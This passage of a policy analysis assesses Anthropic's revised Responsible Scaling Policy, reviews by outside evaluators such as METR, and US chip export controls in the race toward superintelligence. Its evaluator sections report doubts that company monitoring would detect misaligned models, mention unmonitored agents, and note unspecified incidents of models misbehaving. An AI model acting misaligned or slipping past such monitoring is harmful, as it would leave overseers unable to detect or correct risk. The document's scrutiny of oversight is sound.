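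The old policy also gave the company a reason not to check too carefully whether a model had crossed a threshold. Declaring that one had could trigger very expensive protections or a pause, and the company's own staff decided whether to make that declaration.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but became more positive. They think a company that wouldn't have paused does better to admit it than to keep the promise and later argue its way out. That seems right about the choice Anthropic faced in 2026, but it is little comfort to anyone who had relied on the promise since 2023. The two researchers also concede that something valuable was lost. An actual pause would have been a believable signal of danger because it would have been costly. If a company reported that the risk was too high but carried on anyway, the report would not have the same effect.

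Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. The next month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and changes to the rules on redaction and review. Frequent revisions make sense when the technology changes this fast, but they make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its promise, because the promise may have changed since the company trained the model.

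### What outside reviewers found

In May, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's first risk report (METR 2026). It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR then updated its review, anticipating changes to the report.

Anthropic published its second report, which was 186 pages long, in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a guide to it for readers interested in cybersecurity, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the filters meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons. It had therefore fallen short even on the commitment it had most clearly kept.

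METR staff reviewed the misalignment chapter in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but did neither.

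This is awkward for the strategy because the policies were supposed to make safeguards keep pace with the models' abilities. If people are safe mainly because the models can't yet do enough harm, every improvement in the models reduces that safety, and a reviewer who agrees that risk is low in July can't promise it will still be low the following July.

The problem of thresholds arose again in November, when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief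 executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slower pace.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei had promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. Anthropic compares the team's six members to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can require the removal of certain narrow kinds of information, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut is justified. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

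Secrecy is still a serious limit. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader power than it had described three weeks before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

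Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. The last reason is the strongest. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its examiners, because the law requires them. But Gyges counts a check as meaningful only if it can stop a company, and evaluators can be useful without that power. For example, METR said publicly that a company's risk report was inadequate while that company still had a veto over the review.

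In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries instead that auditors have no accepted standard for checking claims about loss of control over AI. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra still values outside evaluators, but thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". On this view, METR's most useful work for now may be to find out what a good standard would look like.

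### More testing, more expertise, some law

Judged by direction, the strategy has a fairly good record. Anthropic built and improved filters for dangerous content to meet its own level 3 standard, and turned on the full set of protections in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first such policy, and 11 companies besides Anthropic now have them. Many of these policies were less strict from the start, and many never mentioned withdrawing a model.

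Testing by outsiders also grew. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. The risk reports have made public some things that a company would prefer to hide. The headings in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) include training on misaligned behaviour during the production of a real model, and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

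California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says its policy was meant to encourage requirements like these. Amodei says the company supported California's law, SB 53, when supporting regulation was politically dangerous, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his full reply to critics.

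However, the law covers less than the voluntary promises did. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, calls this framework weaker than the original policy and says nothing in it binds the company when it uses models internally. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Keeping ambitious goals and enforceable duties in separate documents makes it less risky for a company to publish either.

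### Whether binding limits came nearer

A harder test is whether the steps led towards rules that could make a company stop. Anthropic's own assessment in February was discouraging. It had hoped that crossing thresholds would win government support, but US national politics had shifted towards competition and growth, and discussion of safety had made little progress there. By April, at least one early promoter of the policies had concluded that promises from individual companies were unlikely to hold.

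The wider 2024 plan had also run into other problems. AI had advanced quickly, leaving less time for the later stages. Ambitious attempts to understand the internal workings of models had not produced major results. Anthropic had hired so much of the field's talent that some people doubted whether AI safety was still an independent field, although others called this an exaggeration. On the positive side, practical alignment work was going better than expected, and the American public remained very sceptical of AI.

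Some direct evidence supports the old fear of substitution. In October, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin objected that it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a dangerous system. The bill was only a draft, and Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Still, the episode shows how a company with a reputation for safety can shape the rules that others had hoped would restrain it.

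Events in the autumn of 2026 don't clearly support either side. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety, as Cotra notes, and a number of researchers and industry leaders called for a slower pace. Both followed a run of incidents in which models misbehaved and an apparent speeding-up of progress. Anthropic had by then dropped its promise to pause, so some restraint was possible without it. But the earlier steps may have prepared people to act when the opportunity came. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to a slower pace, and METR could send a team within weeks partly because it had already spent a year reviewing risk reports.

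That suggests a more modest role for small steps. They don't seem to have created much demand for binding limits, but they produced trained people and working methods that could be used once demand appeared. This helps only if demand appears in time. Someone who expects to rely on such demand should put more effort into preparing draft laws and enforcement plans that are ready to use, and less into persuading another company to publish a policy.

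Nobody can observe what would have happened if the companies had made no promises, which limits both verdicts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have copied Anthropic, or they may have responded to governments, which asked for voluntary commitments at the Bletchley summit in 2023 and the Seoul summit in 2024. Without the policies, California might have passed a weaker law for lack of a model, or a stronger one because legislators would have had no company document to defer to. The promise to pause did not hold, but that does not prove that its critics had a better strategy, because nobody knows what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere. A campaign for an immediate halt in 2023 would have faced the same rivalry between companies and the same change of government in Washington.

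### What a reader could have seen in 2023

Several weaknesses were visible in the first policy, before anyone knew how it would turn out.

Anthropic hoped that governments would help by the time models reached the higher levels, but its policy included no date for that help and no plan in case it never came. The later levels were also undefined, so nobody could estimate the chance of completing the strategy, and the decision to start a risky strategy depends on that chance.

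Anthropic could revise or withdraw the policy whenever it wished, with no penalty beyond embarrassment, because no customer, investor or regulator would have a claim against it. A company that wanted to make the promise harder to break could have written it into contracts or asked a legislature to enforce it.

The promise already depended on others because of the emergency clause, and it became fragile once Anthropic widened that clause. If each of three close rivals has an independent 80% chance of keeping equivalent safeguards, the chance that all of them do is about 51%. With five such rivals, it falls to about 33%. More competitors therefore made the promise weaker, even if each was as responsible as the others.

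The company also decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold. That might have worked if the tests gave clear answers, but when they didn't, the decision fell to people with a strong interest in a particular answer.

Embedded evaluators do better on some of these points. Anthropic committed to them without waiting for its rivals, and METR can now dispute the company's reading of its own tests from the inside. But the company can still end the arrangement, and the evaluators cannot stop it from releasing a model. Campaigners who want this step to last should press legislators to make such access a legal duty while both companies publicly say they want it.

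## When the target decides the sign: chip export controls

US controls on AI chips have been legally binding from the start, which the companies' safety promises never were. The controls rest on the directional reasoning that a larger American lead is safer, so keeping computing power away from China helps. This conflates two claims, that the controls widen the lead and that a wider lead is good. In its scoring matrix, the funder assumed the first claim and reached different answers on the second under different targets.

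### What the rules restrict

The United States has restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China since 2019 and of advanced AI chips since 2022, according to CNAS, a Washington think tank. From October 2022, exporters of the best chips needed a licence, which officials would refuse by default. The government tightened the rules several times. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped exports of computing power to most countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.

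In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, to approved Chinese buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, now reviews license applications case by case for chips below set limits on processing performance and memory speed. Exporters must certify that a sale won't delay any American customer's order. They can send China and Macau at most one chip for every two of the same model that they ship to American customers. Independent laboratories in the United States must test each shipment, and buyers must screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that Trump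 also put a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips, which the government can collect when foreign-made chips arrive for testing.

A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could still rent one in another country. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese firms this kind of access. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, which is about 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule. The interim final rule also requires licences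 for exports to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and formally abolishes most of the Diffusion Rule.

Officials appealed to American leadership when they loosened the controls in January and again when they tightened them in November. The January text cites the need to maintain "technological superiority", and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that selling the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". These are different targets. Every exported chip narrows the gap in computing power, but it may also keep Chinese companies reliant on American technology. Whether selling the H200 widens the American lead therefore depends on whether the lead is measured by computing power or by Chinese reliance on American technology.

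### Whether the controls widen the lead

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts America's advantage over China in computing power at roughly sevenfold. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI examine one of China's biggest sites. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably holds. They estimate that Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, with a range of 3% to 12%. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

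Export controls explain only part of this. In testimony to a House committee in April, Kyle Chan also blamed a shortage of capital. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. China would therefore be behind even without the controls, though probably by less.

The lead in models is much smaller, at six to nine months by Wang's estimate. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains how both figures can be right. A Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips for one excellent model and still lack the computing power to run many experiments or serve customers worldwide. The controls have therefore limited China's AI industry more than its best model, but the best model matters most to someone worried about who reaches superintelligence first.

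Critics say the export controls push China to make its own chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers have started running popular models on Chinese-made chips and are beginning to train on them too. Running a model is easier for a chip than training one, though. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training for a few more years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

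A ban on foreign chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, but they already have enough. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives about 100, so the computing power Huawei could produce with Chinese memory that year would be about 1% of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would raise that only to about 11%.

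The controls on equipment and memory seem to hold back Chinese chipmaking more than the controls on chips encourage it, at least for now. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve a good deal by 2030 without catching up to Nvidia. The longer-term effect is harder to predict, and CNAS warned in 2025 that Chinese investment could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control.

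The Chinese government also favours its own chipmakers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent may each buy up to 100,000 H200s under their American licences but must keep most of them outside mainland China. This weakens the case for selling H200s to keep China dependent on American chips, since the Chinese government can limit their use even when the US allows the sales.

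Licensing decisions and smuggling could change the gap faster than Huawei can. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) covers licences the bureau granted between December 2025 and May 2026. If those chips were all H200s, which have about the same raw processing power as H100s, they would have nearly eleven times the processing power of Huawei's Horinger site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

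Far fewer have arrived. Kessler told Congress in July that only a very small quantity had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth in one quarter before it stopped licensed shipments in November (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

Nobody knows how many chips China has obtained illegally. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026) values the restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be 250,000 chips, or about three Horingers if each chip matched an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without better information about who the customers are.

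On balance, the controls have probably widened the gap in computing power and will probably keep it wide until about 2028. How much they have added to the lead in models is much less certain.

### A lead for a US-led project

Supporters of a US-led project want the lead because it would give them more time. In a May 2026 essay, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a "commanding lead", partly because they tightened chip controls. In the other, China is competitive near the frontier. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese rivals, but its argument may still be right.

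A gap in computing power may also matter more later than it does now. If the AI Futures Project's sixfold slowdown for a tenth of the computing power scales in the same way, a seventh slows the final acceleration towards superintelligence by a factor of

6^(log₁₀ 7) ≈ 4.5.

A stage that took an American project one year would take a Chinese one four and a half, provided that nobody stole the model.

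However, the time a company can spend on extra safety work is limited by its lead over its nearest rival, foreign or domestic. Suppose the leading American developer is nine months ahead of China and two months ahead of another American company. If controls stretch the lead over China to eighteen months, the developer still has only two months for extra safety work. To use the rest of the lead over China, American companies would have to agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) adds that a US slowdown would also require restraint from China. Under this target, tighter controls therefore help much more with a domestic limit than without one.

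### A lead where states deter one another

For someone who wants a balance of power, the danger is that China might go to war rather than lose the race. Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and ask when the United States could race without a serious risk of war. They find three cases, each with a problem. China might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. The United States might keep the project secret, but its construction sites and electricity use would reveal it. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

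If they are right, any lead wide enough to be useful would also frighten China. Spying doesn't solve the problem, because if China can steal the models, the lead shrinks, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

Some invented numbers show how the danger could appear suddenly. Suppose Beijing thinks that sabotage has a 60% chance of stopping the American project and a 15% chance of starting a war, and that war would be twice as bad as losing the race. Let d be the chance of an American victory if China does nothing. Counting defeat as 1 and war as 2, sabotage looks worthwhile to Beijing if

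0.6d > 0.15 × 2,

which means that d must be above 50%. Chip controls that raise d from 20% to 40% provoke nothing, but controls that raise it from 40% to 60% do. Better security could remove the temptation, but also the threat that this kind of balance relies on.

People who favour a lead have some good replies. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a general technological advantage, which most American politicians want, from a race to superintelligence. They also accept that if AI improves gradually, other countries can keep up well enough to avoid a decisive defeat, which gives China much less reason to attack. So far, China has answered the controls mainly with economic measures, such as investing in its own chips and, in December 2024, banning exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking.

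The first reply works only if Beijing can tell the difference. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the restricted hardware as "super intelligence" chips, which hardly suggests a general interest in staying ahead. China has also not used force so far, but that is weak evidence about what it would do if it believed superintelligence was a year away and expected to lose.

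### A lead as a bargaining chip

Katzke and Futerman think the two countries could agree to hold back, because they face a trust dilemma, a situation in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then better if

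10p > 2p + (1 − p),

so a government needs to be only about 11% confident in its rival. Verification could be poor and still be good enough.

This result depends on payoffs that make being left behind only slightly worse than an open race. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's assumption that governments regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If racing alone is worth 8 and being left behind is worth −9, p has to be above 83%. An agreement is still possible, but only if the verification technology works well.

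A wider American lead moves the two countries' thresholds in opposite directions. China expects less from a race it will probably lose, so it needs less reassurance before it holds back. A lead could therefore persuade China to accept an enforced tie. The United States expects more from the race, so it needs more reassurance. If Washington came to value winning alone at more than 10, no promise from China would be enough. The lead helps the talks only if the American government is willing to give it up.

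Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports a longer lead, partly because it would increase American leverage in negotiations, and also supports verification technology. These goals are compatible if verification is still possible under the controls. A deal like AI 2040's relies on sales records, which smuggled chips lack, and on a small number of chip factories. If the controls eventually drive China to build a separate supply chain, inspectors will have more factories to watch and less help from foreign suppliers. The controls on equipment and memory delay that supply chain, but they are also the ones China has most reason to resent.

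### Advice without a target

An adviser who has no target can still recommend tracking where the chips are. A US-led project needs this information to find leaks. In a balance of power, each government is less likely to panic if it knows how far ahead the other is. Inspectors enforcing a joint limit would need a list of chips to start from. The January rule helps because it makes exporters name remote users linked to China. Better enforcement would reveal more about where the chips are than a stricter ban that pushed the trade underground.

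It also makes sense to prefer access that the government can withdraw. A data centre in Malaysia can quickly cut off a customer who rents its chips, but nobody can recall an H200 once it is in Shenzhen. Licensed rental therefore leaves more options open than a sale, which is an argument for granting some licences under the November rule instead of treating it as a ban. The advantage is limited, because a customer can keep any model it has already trained on rented chips.

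Refusing a sale is also easier to reverse than making one, and waiting seems fairly low-risk while Huawei is short of memory. But refusing sales for ten years might help create the rival supply chain that CNAS feared, so it's still unclear how long to wait.

The adviser can't say how wide the lead should be, what would be a fair exchange for giving it up, or how Congress should write the controls into law. The Speaker of the House backs legislation to tighten chip export controls, and Pensalwar complains that every safeguard now depends on whoever is president. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, which shows how much can depend on a few officials.

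Someone who wants a US-led project would take away the president's discretion to relax the controls. Someone who wants a negotiated limit would let the president relax them as part of a verified agreement, because otherwise American negotiators would have nothing to offer. A supporter of a balance of power might want the law to keep the gap from becoming too wide or too narrow.
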